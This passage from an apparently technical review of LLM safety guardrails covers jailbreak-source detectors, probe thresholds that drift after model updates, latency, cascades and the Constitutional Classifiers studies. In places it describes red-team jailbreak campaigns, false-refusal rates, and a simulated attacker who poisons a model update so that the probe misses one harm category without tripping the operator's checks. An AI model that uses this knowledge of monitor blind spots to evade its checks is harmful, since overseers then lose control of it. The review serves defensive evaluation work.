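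Some of those errors may come from the format of the model's output. Young reports that this model allowed only 12.5% of harmful prompts, so in many other cases it probably gave no verdict that his software could read. In 11.1% of responses it acted as a chatbot and wrote a long answer instead of classifying the prompt. A deployed system might block or pass such a request, depending on how the surrounding software handles a missing verdict.

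The new prompts don't represent attacks in general. Many of them present a harmful request as business or research, and Young acknowledges that he may have favoured styles he expected to work. His margin of error for the new prompts is 8.2 points. He suspects that some guardrails were trained on the public prompts, but says he can't prove it. A change in style could also explain the drop.

A more systematic approach is to withhold one source at a time. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, did this with eleven methods of writing jailbreaks. They were testing a detector that watches a stream of attack prompts and raises an alarm when the prompts seem to come from an unfamiliar method. For each known method, it measures how far a prompt's internal representation lies from that method's usual prompts, then calculates

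p = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (1 + number of calibration prompts).

A low p means the method explains the prompt poorly. For each known method, the detector averages −ln p over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm when the lowest of these averages stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row, so every known method has to fit badly before it raises an alarm. The threshold was 2.386, which corresponds to a geometric mean p of about 0.09.

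The detector detected the withheld method in 46.6% of streams in what appears to be the matching test on the original split. Qian and colleagues then split the same data again with five new seeds and recalibrated the threshold. The new threshold was 2.374, and the detection rate was 41.4%. They state that the new split is "not an independent dataset" and not a second population of jailbreaks.

The 95% interval for the second figure runs from 28% to 59%. It comes from resampling the withheld methods, so it reflects uncertainty about which attacks might come next. That uncertainty is much larger than the five-point difference between splits. Testing more methods would reduce it, but dividing the same data a third time would not.

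The detector did worst on methods that resembled a known one. Across the eleven methods, the detection rate correlated at 0.98 with a measure of how badly the best-fitting known method explained the prompts. This is expected because both figures come from the same p-values. Still, it means that the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that no new method has appeared.

### When the language model changes

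If developers replace the language model, a probe receives activations it was never trained on, even when every prompt is the same. Ordinary text classifiers don't have this problem.

Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the language model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates between public models with up to 9 billion parameters, two of them on two data sets, which makes 18 test cells. A guardrail "fails closed" if its FPR at least doubles and "fails open" if its FPR falls by at least half.

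| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Typical update | From a base model to its instruction-tuned version | From one instruction-tuned version or training stage to the next |
| Prompt format | Raw text | Mostly the model's chat format |
| Failed closed | 8 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Failed open | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| FPR changed by less than a factor of two | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

Shire and Kim warn against concluding that updating a finished chat model is safer than turning a base model into one, because the prompt format and the way the probe read the prompt also differed between phases. The second-phase counts are sensitive to how the probe read the prompt. When it read only the last position of the formatted prompt instead of averaging over the user's message, none of the nine cells failed closed, and two cells failed open that had not done so before. The researchers also chose the layer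 again for that test, so the reading position may not be the only cause. Four of the ten fail-closed results are also borderline, because their ranges over the random splits include a ratio of two.

The FPR rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when Mistral-7B's instruction-tuned version replaced its base model. For a million requests of which 1,000 are harmful, that would mean about 151,000 false flags instead of 10,000. Recall also rose, from 40% to 79%, so an operator who tracked only recall would have seen an improvement.

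AUROC changed by 0.0058 in that cell and by no more than that in any other. Shire and Kim also tried a published rule that classes a probe as stale if its AUROC drops by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70. None of the 18 cells met either condition, so the rule would have missed the one that failed open, where an update to Mistral's instruction-tuned model cut recall from 74% to 37% while AUROC moved from 0.978 to 0.973.

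A stable overall FPR can hide a change for particular users. After an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the FPR on the main benign test set was only 17% higher, but the probe flagged XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words, 2.2 times as often.

### The two-moment model

FPR can move this far while AUROC stays still because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Shire and Kim found that they could explain most of the change with just the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores, which statisticians call the first two moments. Their model replaces each old score x with

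new score = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it. They then count how many of the new scores reach the old threshold.

Guardrail A, with its threshold at 2.326 and an FPR of 1%, makes a simple example. Suppose an update moves the mean of its benign scores from 0 to 0.5 and their standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. The FPR becomes

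1 − Φ[(2.326 − 0.5)/1.2] = 1 − Φ(1.52) = 6.4%.

The shift alone would raise the FPR to 3.4%, and the wider spread alone would raise it to 2.6%. If the update changes the harmful scores by the same formula, the ranking of items doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.983, while the FNR falls from 25% to 7%. Moving the threshold to 0.5 + 1.2 × 2.326, or 3.291, would restore both original error rates.

If the update changed only the benign scores, AUROC would drop to 0.945. An AUROC check can therefore catch some updates, but not those that move harmful and benign scores together.

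For the second phase, Shire and Kim recorded this model's predictions in their own repository before they had any test scores. They tested it at several layers for each update, which gave 63 cells. The model's predicted change in FPR was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of cells, compared with 73.0% for a version that used the shift alone. In most cells the FPR had barely changed, which made them easy to predict. Among the 22 cells where it had changed more, the full model was within that factor in 17 and the shift alone in nine.

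This test shows that the mean and standard deviation of the new scores are usually enough to describe the change. Since both have to be calculated from scores collected after the change, the test doesn't show that anyone could forecast it.

An operator can get those numbers after an update by rescoring the benign prompts that originally set the threshold. If the scores are roughly normal, the estimated change in FPR is

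ratio = {1 − Φ[(t − μ₁)/σ₁]} / {1 − Φ[(t − μ₀)/σ₀]}.

Shire and Kim's check raises an alarm if this ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For guardrail A, the ratio would be 6.4. The table compares the check with others on 156 combinations of update, data set and layer from the first phase. A case counts as damaged if the probe failed closed or open on separate test prompts.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases passed |
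|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| FPR estimated from mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored benign prompts at or above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The plain count does about as well as the formula and requires no assumptions about the shape of the score distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects slightly more damage, but it also flags nearly half of the undamaged cases, because scores can change without affecting the FPR much.

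The type of training also seems to matter. Shire and Kim fine-tuned some copies of a Mistral model on general instructions and others on safety data, for the same number of steps. After 25 steps, the FPR at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times with one of the safety data sets. They suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. But they trained only one copy for each combination of data and number of steps. Their published ranges come from different splits of the benign test prompts and don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

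### Resetting the threshold

Rescoring the stored benign prompts with the updated model and setting a new 1% threshold fixes the problem. In the nine first-phase cells, this brought the average FPR back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, with no need to label new prompts.

Resetting the threshold to a 1% FPR doesn't always restore the old recall. In the Mistral cell with the largest rise, recall was 39.6% before the update, 79.1% after it, and 35.1% after the reset, so the apparent gain came entirely from flagging more prompts. On the other data set, the same update lowered recall at a 1% FPR from 71.3% to 62.6%, although AUROC fell by only 0.004. In the other seven cells, recall after the reset was close to or above its old value.

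Shire and Kim also tried mapping the new model's activations back onto the old model's, without changing the threshold. AUROC held up well, but with one of their two ways of fitting the map, the FPR missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cells of both phases. A repair that preserves the ranking may still leave the guardrail at the wrong operating point.

The stored prompts have to be benign and resemble the benign prompts that the guardrail will see. If ten of the 1,000 were harmful prompts with very high scores, they would take the top ten places and push the 1% threshold above every benign prompt's score. The researchers tested this kind of contamination in all nine first-phase cells, and the reset guardrail flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Operators therefore need to protect the stored set from tampering and labelling mistakes.

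### Opponents who adapt

None of the perturbations so far depends on the guardrail's decisions. An attacker needs only one miss and can use failed attempts to choose the next one, so testing random changes can't replace a deliberate search. Suppose a guardrail misses one in every 1,000 rewordings of a harmful request. If researchers tried 100 random rewordings, there would be about a 90% chance that they found no misses and the guardrail looked perfectly stable.

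Deliberate changes can also evade the operator's checks. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the model update and wants the probe to miss one category of harm. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five training runs without triggering either the AUROC rule or the estimated-FPR check. Testing the probe on a small labelled set of harmful prompts from each category did reveal the drop in detection. However, Shire and Kim designed this test after seeing the attack and did not simulate an attacker trying to evade it.

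*Formal verification* tries to avoid relying on particular attacks by proving a claim about every point in a region. *Beyond Red-Teaming* applies it to the three hate-speech classifiers from the section on threshold sweeps. The researchers collected each classifier's internal representations of 10,000 harmful items and drew a box around them. Each dimension i of the box has a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. The last layer of the classifier multiplies each dimension by a weight wᵢ and adds a constant b, so the lowest value of z in the box is

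z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

The sigmoid preserves order, so if z_min gives a score above the threshold, every point in the box does too. For example, if two dimensions have weights of 2 and −1 and limits of 1 to 2 and 0 to 1, and b = 0, the lowest z is 2 − 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, that would prove that the classifier flags everything in the box.

None of the classifiers passed. The researchers tried one large box and several smaller ones for each classifier, at two thresholds, and every configuration contained points that the classifier would let through. This was inevitable for the large boxes, because some of the 10,000 harmful items scored far below the thresholds and the boxes contain all of them. A box can also include points that no real prompt would produce, and the researchers can't convert a failing point back into text to check.

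They also calculated what they call probabilistic certificates by fitting normal distributions to the harmful representations. The share of the fitted distribution above the threshold set by Youden's index was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. For BERT they fitted a single normal distribution, so the calculation in effect uses only the mean and variance of the harmful scores.

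BERT's 55% certificate is hard to reconcile with its measured recall of 86% on 100 test items, and the gap is too large to be sampling error. Either the 10,000 items are harder to detect, or the scores don't follow a normal distribution. The researchers could find out which by counting how many of the 10,000 scored above the threshold. At BERT's lower threshold of 0.13, the certificate rises to 100%, but the classifier also flags 59 of the 100 benign items.

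Even a successful proof for a box would cover only the classifier's last layer. The researchers don't verify the much larger network that turns text into the representation, so an attacker might still find a harmful prompt whose representation lies outside the box. The proof would also cover only the kind of harm used to build the box, which here is hate speech.

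## How to read latency figures

Papers on guardrails use "latency" for several different delays. It can mean the time for one call to the classifier, the extra wait before the user sees the first word of an answer, or the time until the answer is complete. Latency is also separate from compute, since running two guards at once instead of one after the other shortens the wait but uses just as much compute.

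### What researchers time

*ADTGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks an answer while an LLM is writing it. The table shows the time taken to generate 1,024-token answers with and without the guard.

| Prompt length | Time to first token | Time to complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 25 → 46 ms (+87%) | 18.9 → 21.4 s (+13%) |
| 2,048 tokens | 203 → 228 ms (+13%) | 19.8 → 22.2 s (+12%) |

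The guard added 22 to 25 ms before the first token and about 2.3 ms to each later one. For the short prompt, the added latency could accurately be reported as 22 ms, 87% or 2.4 seconds.

Some guards write an explanation as well as a verdict. *Protect* (2025), a paper on guardrails for businesses, reports the time to the verdict separately from the time to the end of the explanation. The median time to the verdict was 65 ms for text and 107 ms for images. Software can act on the verdict while the guard is still writing the explanation, so the time to the verdict is the delay that affects users.

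*DreamGuard* reports the mean time per guardrail call, from receiving an agent's proposed action to returning a decision. An agent that takes 20 actions waits for the guardrail 20 times, so a time per call isn't comparable with a time per task.

### Typical requests and slow ones

Half of all requests have a delay at or below the median, 95% at or below the p95, and 99% at or below the p99. A few very slow requests can raise the mean a lot while leaving the median unchanged.

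*Reflex-Guard* (2026) converts each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes it to a small classifier. With logistic regression as the classifier, these two steps took 37.97 ms in total. Whole requests took a median of 40.85 ms and a mean of 53.17 ms, but the p99 was 325.80 ms, eight times the median. With another classifier, the two steps took 37.59 ms, of which classification took only 2.32 ms. The embedding took nearly all of that time, so a faster classifier would barely reduce the total.

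Adding the mean latencies of successive stages gives the mean of their total latency, but this doesn't work for percentiles. Suppose two independent checks run in sequence, and each takes 10 ms for 96% of requests and 200 ms for the other 4%. Each has a p95 of 10 ms, so adding the p95s gives 20 ms. But 7.8% of requests are slow in at least one check, so the pair's p95 is actually 210 ms. Adding p95s can also overestimate the total. If each check's latency instead follows a normal distribution with mean 100 ms and standard deviation 20 ms, the two p95s add up to 266 ms, while the pair's p95 is 247 ms.

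Researchers need to time whole requests to get a pipeline's p95. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* gives a "combined p95" of 118 ms for the four components of its guardrail, against a limit of 150 ms. The guardrail meets the limit if this figure came from timing all four together, but if it is the sum of four separate p95s, the true p95 could be higher or lower. The figure also excludes the large language model that ran centrally in a separate test, where the p95 was 4.10 seconds.

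### Hardware, batches, prompt length and load

Chen timed COGNIT-Guard's larger model at 48.20 ms per prompt from a cold start and 21.77 ms once it was warm and held in the chip's memory. The smaller classifier took 38.91 ms on Chen's own test prompts and 22.79 ms on shorter prompts from another benchmark. *Protect* attributes much of the variation in latency between guard models to their prompt templates, which turn the same user prompt into inputs of different lengths.

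Batching lets a chip process more prompts per second, but each result comes back only when the whole batch is finished. Chen also tested an 8-billion-parameter classifier, CLM-8B, which took 45.78 ms on a single prompt and 6.64 ms per prompt in batches of 64. The second figure is the batch time divided by 64. The whole batch took about 425 ms, so each result took roughly nine times as long as it did without batching.

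Requests also queue when the guard is busy. In the simplest queueing model, with one server and random arrival and processing times,

mean delay = processing time / (1 − share of time the server is busy).

A guard that needs 20 ms per request would have a mean delay of 40 ms when busy half the time and 200 ms when busy 90% of the time. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber uses for customer-facing agents. The guardrail's p99 latency rose from 76.77 ms at 5 requests a second to 104.15 ms at 50. A test that sends one request at a time can't measure how delay grows with load.

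### Where the guard runs

| When the guard runs | Added wait before the first token | If the guard blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Before generation | All of the guard's time | The LLM never runs |
| Alongside the start of generation | Only the time by which the guard is slower than the LLM's first token | The LLM's work so far is wasted |
| During generation | The first check, then a little more per token | The user may have seen part of the answer |
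| After generation | The time to write the whole answer, plus the guard's time | The user sees none of the answer |

Pal and colleagues check each request before the agent receives it and each response before the user sees it, so both checks add directly to the wait. Checking the complete answer also prevents streaming, where text is shown as the LLM writes it. In ADTGuard's test with the short prompt, the unguarded LLM produced its first token after 25 ms but took 18.9 seconds to finish. A guard that waited for the complete answer would delay the first visible word by almost 19 seconds, even if the check were instant.

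Running a guard alongside the LLM can hide the guard's delay. If the guard takes 40 ms and the LLM takes 100 ms to produce a token, the user waits no longer than without the guard. An agent must still wait for the guard's verdict before it does anything irreversible.

For guards that run during generation, *Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides the guard's time per decision by the LLM's time per token. If this ratio is below 1, the guard can block before the next token reaches the user. One guard took 3.7 ms per decision, which gave a ratio of 0.375 with an LLM that took 9.8 ms per token and 0.037 with a larger one that took 99.2 ms. These ratios use averages, so an unusually slow decision could still arrive too late.

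### What a cascade does to the mean and the tail

A cascade escalates only the suspicious requests from its fast first stage to a slower second one. (Anthropic's system is one example.) If the stages run in turn,

mean delay = first-stage time + escalation rate × second-stage time.

The same formula gives the mean compute cost if costs replace the times.

Suppose the first stage takes 20 ms and the second 300 ms. If the cascade escalates 4% of requests, the mean delay is 32 ms. At 6%, the mean rises only to 38 ms, but the p95 jumps from 20 to 320 ms because more than 5% of requests now go through both stages.

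*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) reports a similar jump in latency for its detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks, which escalates about 10% of requests. The p90 was 60 ms and the p95 was 571 ms. Few requests would take close to the mean of 104 ms.

The first-stage threshold affects both the cascade's misses and its delay. In the table below, the first stage is guardrail A from the earlier sections, 0.1% of requests are harmful, and the cascade blocks a request only if both stages flag it. The second stage misses 5% of the harmful requests it receives.

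| First-stage threshold | Escalated | Mean delay | p95 | p99 | FNR of the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 16% | 68 ms | 320 ms | 320 ms | 7% |
| 1.645 | 5.1% | 35 ms | 320 ms | 320 ms | 13% |
| 2.326 | 1.07% | 23 ms | 20 ms | 320 ms | 29% |
| 3.090 | 0.15% | 20 ms | 20 ms | 20 ms | 56% |

If the first stage lets a harmful request through, the second stage never checks it. With the first threshold at 2.326, even a perfect second stage would leave the FNR at 25%. Lowering that threshold catches more harmful requests but sends more harmless ones to the slow stage. Changing the second stage's threshold affects the error rates but not the latency.

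The cascade's mean delay also depends on the prevalence of harmful requests. On a test set that is half harmful, the cascade with a threshold of 2.326 would escalate 38% of requests and have a mean delay of 134 ms. On ordinary traffic the mean is 23 ms.

### COGNIT-Guard's cascade

Chen's cascade sends a prompt to the second stage when the first classifier's confidence in its verdict is below a threshold. Chen tested five thresholds on 635 prompts. With features computed in advance, the first stage took 10.50 ms and the second about 21.76 ms. The FNRs below are calculated from the published accuracy and FPR. The last column shows latency recalculated to include the first stage's delay for every cascaded prompt.

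| Confidence threshold | Escalated | FPR | FNR | Published mean | Recalculated mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (first stage only) | 0% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 10.5 ms | 10.5 ms |
| 0.70 | 8.3% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 11.5 ms | 12.3 ms |
| 0.80 | 33.7% | 0% | 2.3% | 14.3 ms | 17.8 ms |
| 0.90 | 61.3% | 0% | 2.3% | 17.4 ms | 23.8 ms |
| 1.00 (second stage only) | 100% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 21.8 ms | 21.8 ms |

For escalated prompts, the published means appear to count only the second stage's time. At a threshold of 0.80, for example, 0.663 × 10.50 + 0.337 × 21.76 is 14.3 ms. But Chen's formula for the cascade includes the first stage's time for every prompt. By that formula, a cascade with a threshold of 0.90 is slower than the second stage alone.

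Chen also timed a live cascade on 130 prompts. The first stage took 38.91 ms because it had to process the text, and escalating a prompt to the second stage added 28.80 ms. Seven prompts (5.4%) were escalated, and the mean latency was 41.63 ms, with a p95 of 76.25 ms. With one fewer escalation, the p95 would have come from prompts that only the first stage handled. The 95% interval for the escalation rate is about 2% to 11%, so 130 prompts are too few to tell whether the second stage would affect the p95 in regular use.

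The second-stage model alone took 21.77 ms, about half the cascade's mean, but that excludes the time to send it a prompt. If sending the prompt to a deployed version took the same 28.80 ms, the model would take about 51 ms in total, and the cascade would be faster on average.

### Timeouts

A deployed system may wait only so long for a verdict. If the guard takes too long, the system has to pass the request or block it. Passing it adds a false negative if the request is harmful and the guard would have caught it. Blocking it adds a false positive if the request is harmless and the guard would have passed it. If a share q of requests time out, regardless of their content, the changed rates are:

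- Pass on timeout: new FNR = FNR + q(1 − FNR).
- Block on timeout: new FPR = FPR + q(1 − FPR).

Suppose developers set the time limit at guardrail A's p99 latency, so that 1% of requests time out. Letting those requests through raises the FNR from 25% to about 26%. Blocking them raises the FPR from 1% to about 2%, which adds about 9,900 false blocks per million requests.

In a cascade, timeouts tend to affect the suspicious requests, because those go to the slow second stage. If 5% of second-stage calls time out in the invented cascade with a first threshold of 2.326, that is only 0.05% of all requests, but letting them through raises the FNR from 29% to 32%. An attacker might also cause timeouts on purpose by sending very long prompts. A test that waits for every verdict, however late, does not measure any of these errors.

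### When blocking shortens a run

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* divides an agent's mean time per task with a guardrail by its mean time without one. On harmless household tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, this latency ratio was 0.91 for Llama Guard when it checked the text of the agent's plan, so the agent was faster with the guardrail than without it. The ratio for RoboSafe was 20.40.

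A guardrail can lower the average by ending some tasks early. If it blocks a share b of tasks, a blocked task takes a fraction r of its normal time, and the guard's own work adds g, then

latency ratio = 1 − b(1 − r) + g.

Llama Guard blocked 18% of the harmless tasks. If it added almost no time itself, a ratio of 0.91 between guarded and unguarded time would mean that blocked tasks took about half their normal time. This is plausible, because in the attack tests with GPT-4o as the planner, tasks that this version of Llama Guard blocked took 0.30 to 0.88 times as long as they did unguarded. Blocking could therefore explain the whole apparent speed-up, though the attack tests used a different planner and different tasks.

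Some of the difference may also be noise. AgentSpec, a guard made of simple rules, took 0.00 seconds per task to run its checks and blocked few harmless tasks, yet its ratio with GPT-4o was 1.03. Frequent blocking also doesn't guarantee a lower average. With DeepSeek-V3.2, EMBGuard blocked more harmless plans than Llama Guard (27%), but its ratio was above 1.

RoboSafe blocked 75% of the harmless tasks but still made the agent far slower, because it consults an LLM before every action and can make the agent replan. With GPT-4o, its checks took 22.81 seconds per task, compared with 0.12 to 0.60 seconds for the versions of Llama Guard and EMBGuard. The ratio of task time with RoboSafe to task time without it was 4.45. This ratio also depends on how fast the agent is without a guard. A guard that adds 10 seconds doubles the length of a 10-second task but makes a one-second task eleven times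 as long.

The latency ratio counts a blocked task as a quick one, even though the user gets nothing from it. Time per completed task avoids this problem. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent completed 62% of harmless tasks without a guard and 21% with RoboSafe, so RoboSafe multiplied the time per completed task by about 61.

Stopping early is useful when a guardrail blocks a genuine attack. Llama Guard stopped attacks after 2% to 6% of the unguarded task time when it checked the instruction text, before the agent started planning.

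### RealGuard

Some guards are slow because they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. GuardReasoner, for example, writes about 270 tokens of reasoning per item. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to replace this text with a few internal steps, in which the model feeds its hidden state back into itself. For models with 8 billion parameters, this cut the time per item from 792 to 56.83 ms, and F1 for harmful requests rose from 80.98% to 82.82%.

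However, recall fell from 89.62% to 88.34%, so the faster guard missed slightly more harmful requests. The drop may be chance, because recall had a standard deviation of 0.8 points over three training runs. Accuracy rose, which suggests fewer false alarms.

Liu and colleagues measured a time of 57 ms per item in batches of eight. If they calculated this by dividing each batch's time by eight, every request in the batch waited about 455 ms, so 57 ms would understate the delay a user experiences. The speed-up over GuardReasoner would still be about 14 times at that batch size.

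A version trained to give a verdict with no reasoning took 67.70 ms, so nearly all the time saved comes from not writing the reasoning out. Its request F1 was 81.56%, against 83.64% for RealGuard in the matching run, which suggests that RealGuard's internal steps improve accuracy. Oddly, the version with no reasoning was slower than RealGuard, so differences of about 10 ms in these timings may not mean much. A separate model can explain a RealGuard verdict on request, which takes another 245 ms.

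### Pareto fronts

One guardrail *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of guardrails that no other guardrail dominates. The table shows five of the systems that Liu and colleagues compared. Qwen3Guard's results use its lenient setting, which treats borderline content as safe.

| Guardrail | Time per item | Request F1 | Request recall |
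|---|---|---|---|
| RealGuard-1B | 27 ms | 79.3% | 86.7% |
| RealGuard-3B | 49 ms | 81.3% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 54 ms | 83.7% | 78.3% |
| RealGuard-8B | 57 ms | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 792 ms | 81.0% | 89.6% |

Which guardrails are on the Pareto front depends on which measures researchers include. Qwen3Guard-4B dominates RealGuard-8B on time and F1, but not when recall is included, because it misses 22% of harmful requests and RealGuard-8B misses 12%. A guardrail on the front may still be a poor choice. With recall included, no other guardrail in the table dominates GuardReasoner-8B, but its advantage over RealGuard-3B is half a point of recall, and it takes 16 times as long.

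### One score for 48 configurations

Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, searched 48 guardrail configurations for the language model Mistral-7B. Each configuration turned each of four safety instructions on or off and used either no filter or a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8. The paper calls the 0.8 filter "strict", although a higher threshold blocks less. The tests used 50 malware prompts, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts.

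A search program called Optuna then looked for good configurations without testing them all. It ran 24 trials on ten prompts of each kind, and Abdulkadir retested the best five on the full sets. This took about an eighth of the time of the full search and found similar configurations. Optuna ranked them by one score, where lower is better:

score = 0.4 × malware success + 0.4 × jailbreak success + 0.1 × harmful responses to harmless prompts + 0.1 × latency.

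Two of the 48 configurations show what this score hides.

| Configuration | Malware success | Jailbreak success | Harmful responses to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions, 0.8 filter | 38% | 90% | 32% |
| Three instructions, 0.5 filter | 42% | 90% | 16% |

If the rates are expressed as fractions, both configurations score 0.544 before latency. Under these weights, two more successful malware prompts out of 50 count the same as eight more apparently harmful responses to harmless prompts. That trade-off may suit only some products, and it isn't visible in the total. Abdulkadir acknowledges that the weights are arbitrary and that a real deployment would probably treat the measures as separate goals.

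A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose three guardrails score (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on misses and delay, each scaled so that 0 is best and 1 is worst. None dominates another. If the weights add up to 1, the third guardrail always gets 0.6 and at least one of the others gets 0.5 or less, so no choice of weights would select the third.

The filter added little latency in this search. It took about 0.1 seconds, while the LLM took seven to nine seconds. Without safety instructions, malware prompts took 8.70 seconds with no filter and 8.64 seconds with the filter at 0.5, so chance variation in the LLM's time was larger than the time the filter added.

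The bigger problem, which Abdulkadir also acknowledges, is that the same classifier filtered the responses and judged them. It judged 42% of the unguarded model's answers to harmless prompts as harmful. At the same threshold, the filter would have replaced about the same share with refusals. Because the classifier judged many of those refusals harmless, these false positives lowered the reported rate to 22%, which counts as an improvement.

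The jailbreak results have the opposite problem. If the judge also used a threshold of 0.5, it would rate every answer that passed the 0.5 filter as harmless. The 90% of jailbreaks it counted as successful would then all be refusals, which the classifier rated as harmful because it reads the prompt together with the response. The study shows that an automatic search can find low-scoring configurations quickly, but the scores are poor evidence that those configurations are safe.

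### A comparison of current guardrails

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026) compared specialist guard models such as Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4, Granite Guardian 4.1 and Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, along with OpenAI's moderation service and two general-purpose models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes the Nemotron models and the chips used in the tests. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently.

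The comparison plots average F1 against average latency. A separate plot shows recall against the share of safe content allowed (1 − FPR). The F1 scores come from 7,232 prompts in three public data sets. The firm tested only prompts, so its results don't cover checks on model answers.

To measure latency, Artificial Analysis sent each model 450 prompts, one at a time, after 20 uncounted warm-up requests. It timed the full response, so the figures for models that reason before answering include the reasoning time. It ran most models on its own servers with B200-class chips but had to time OpenAI's service over the internet, so that figure includes network delay and isn't directly comparable with the rest.

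This method is good for comparing the models' own speeds on the same hardware. It leaves out queueing, so a developer would need to repeat the test at the expected request rate. The developer would also need more prompts to measure the slowest requests, because with 450 prompts the p99 depends on only the slowest four or five.

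## One published study read in full: Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues presented *Constitutional Classifiers++* at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Their paper includes component ablations, a cascade, a test of weights, and long attack tests by paid outsiders, so nearly every check from the earlier sections applies to it.

The classifiers are designed only to stop Anthropic's Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and what isn't, and an LLM uses it to write training examples of both kinds. The main threat is a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field.

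### The 2025 system

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, introduced the method, using one classifier for prompts and another for answers. They offered rewards to outside testers, called red-teamers, for breaking a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

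But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The researchers then built a version that covered only chemical weapons and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. They tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks, of which 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers. The abstract gives the thousands of hours and the 0.38% together, but they belong to different systems with different thresholds, so they don't describe any one system's operating point.

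A public trial of a system focused on chemical weapons went less well. According to Anthropic's announcement of the 2025 system, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak it on eight questions. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal.

Sharma and colleagues also compared components on a sample of the red-teamers' prompts. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training, 14% with safety training, 2% with the prompt classifier added and 0.5% with the answer classifier added as well. They don't give a result for the answer classifier without the prompt classifier, so the 1.5-point drop from adding it may understate what it could do alone.

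### Four systems

The 2026 paper compares four systems:

- **Last generation** is the researchers' own rebuild of the 2025 design. A classifier based on Claude Haiku 3.5 reads the prompt, and a smaller model reads the answer.
- **Exchange classifier** uses one Haiku 3.5 classifier to read the answer together with the prompt.
- **Two-stage cascade** screens everything with a small exchange classifier and escalates about 10% of traffic to a larger one based on Haiku 4.5.
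- **Production grade** replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of Claude's internal activations. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic, then combines the scores from the probe and the larger classifier.

The table shows the results that Cunningham and colleagues report.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
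|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production grade | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight test questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's. Another LLM scores the answers against a list of expected details.

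The exchange classifier did better than the last generation on both vulnerabilities and refusals, so a different threshold can't explain the improvement. But the new classifier is larger than the old answer classifier, and it also receives the prompt along with the answer. The 2025 study found that larger classifiers catch more attacks at the same FPR. A control with separate prompt and answer classifiers, both based on Haiku 3.5, would show how much of the gain comes from classifying the prompt and answer together.

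### The probe ablations

The probe adds little computation because Claude computes the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

The probe is harder to train than an ordinary classifier because it must score every token, while each training exchange has only a single label and many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. If half of the exchanges with a certain opening later turn harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 0.5.

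The researchers made two changes to deal with this. First, they averaged the probe's output z over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. Second, they gave each position t in the exchange a weight in the training loss of

w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ e^(z̄/τ),

where z̄ is the averaged output, the sum covers all positions and τ is set to 1. If three positions have averages of −2, 0 and 2, their weights are 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%. A harmless opening with a low score therefore barely counts, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is heavily penalised.

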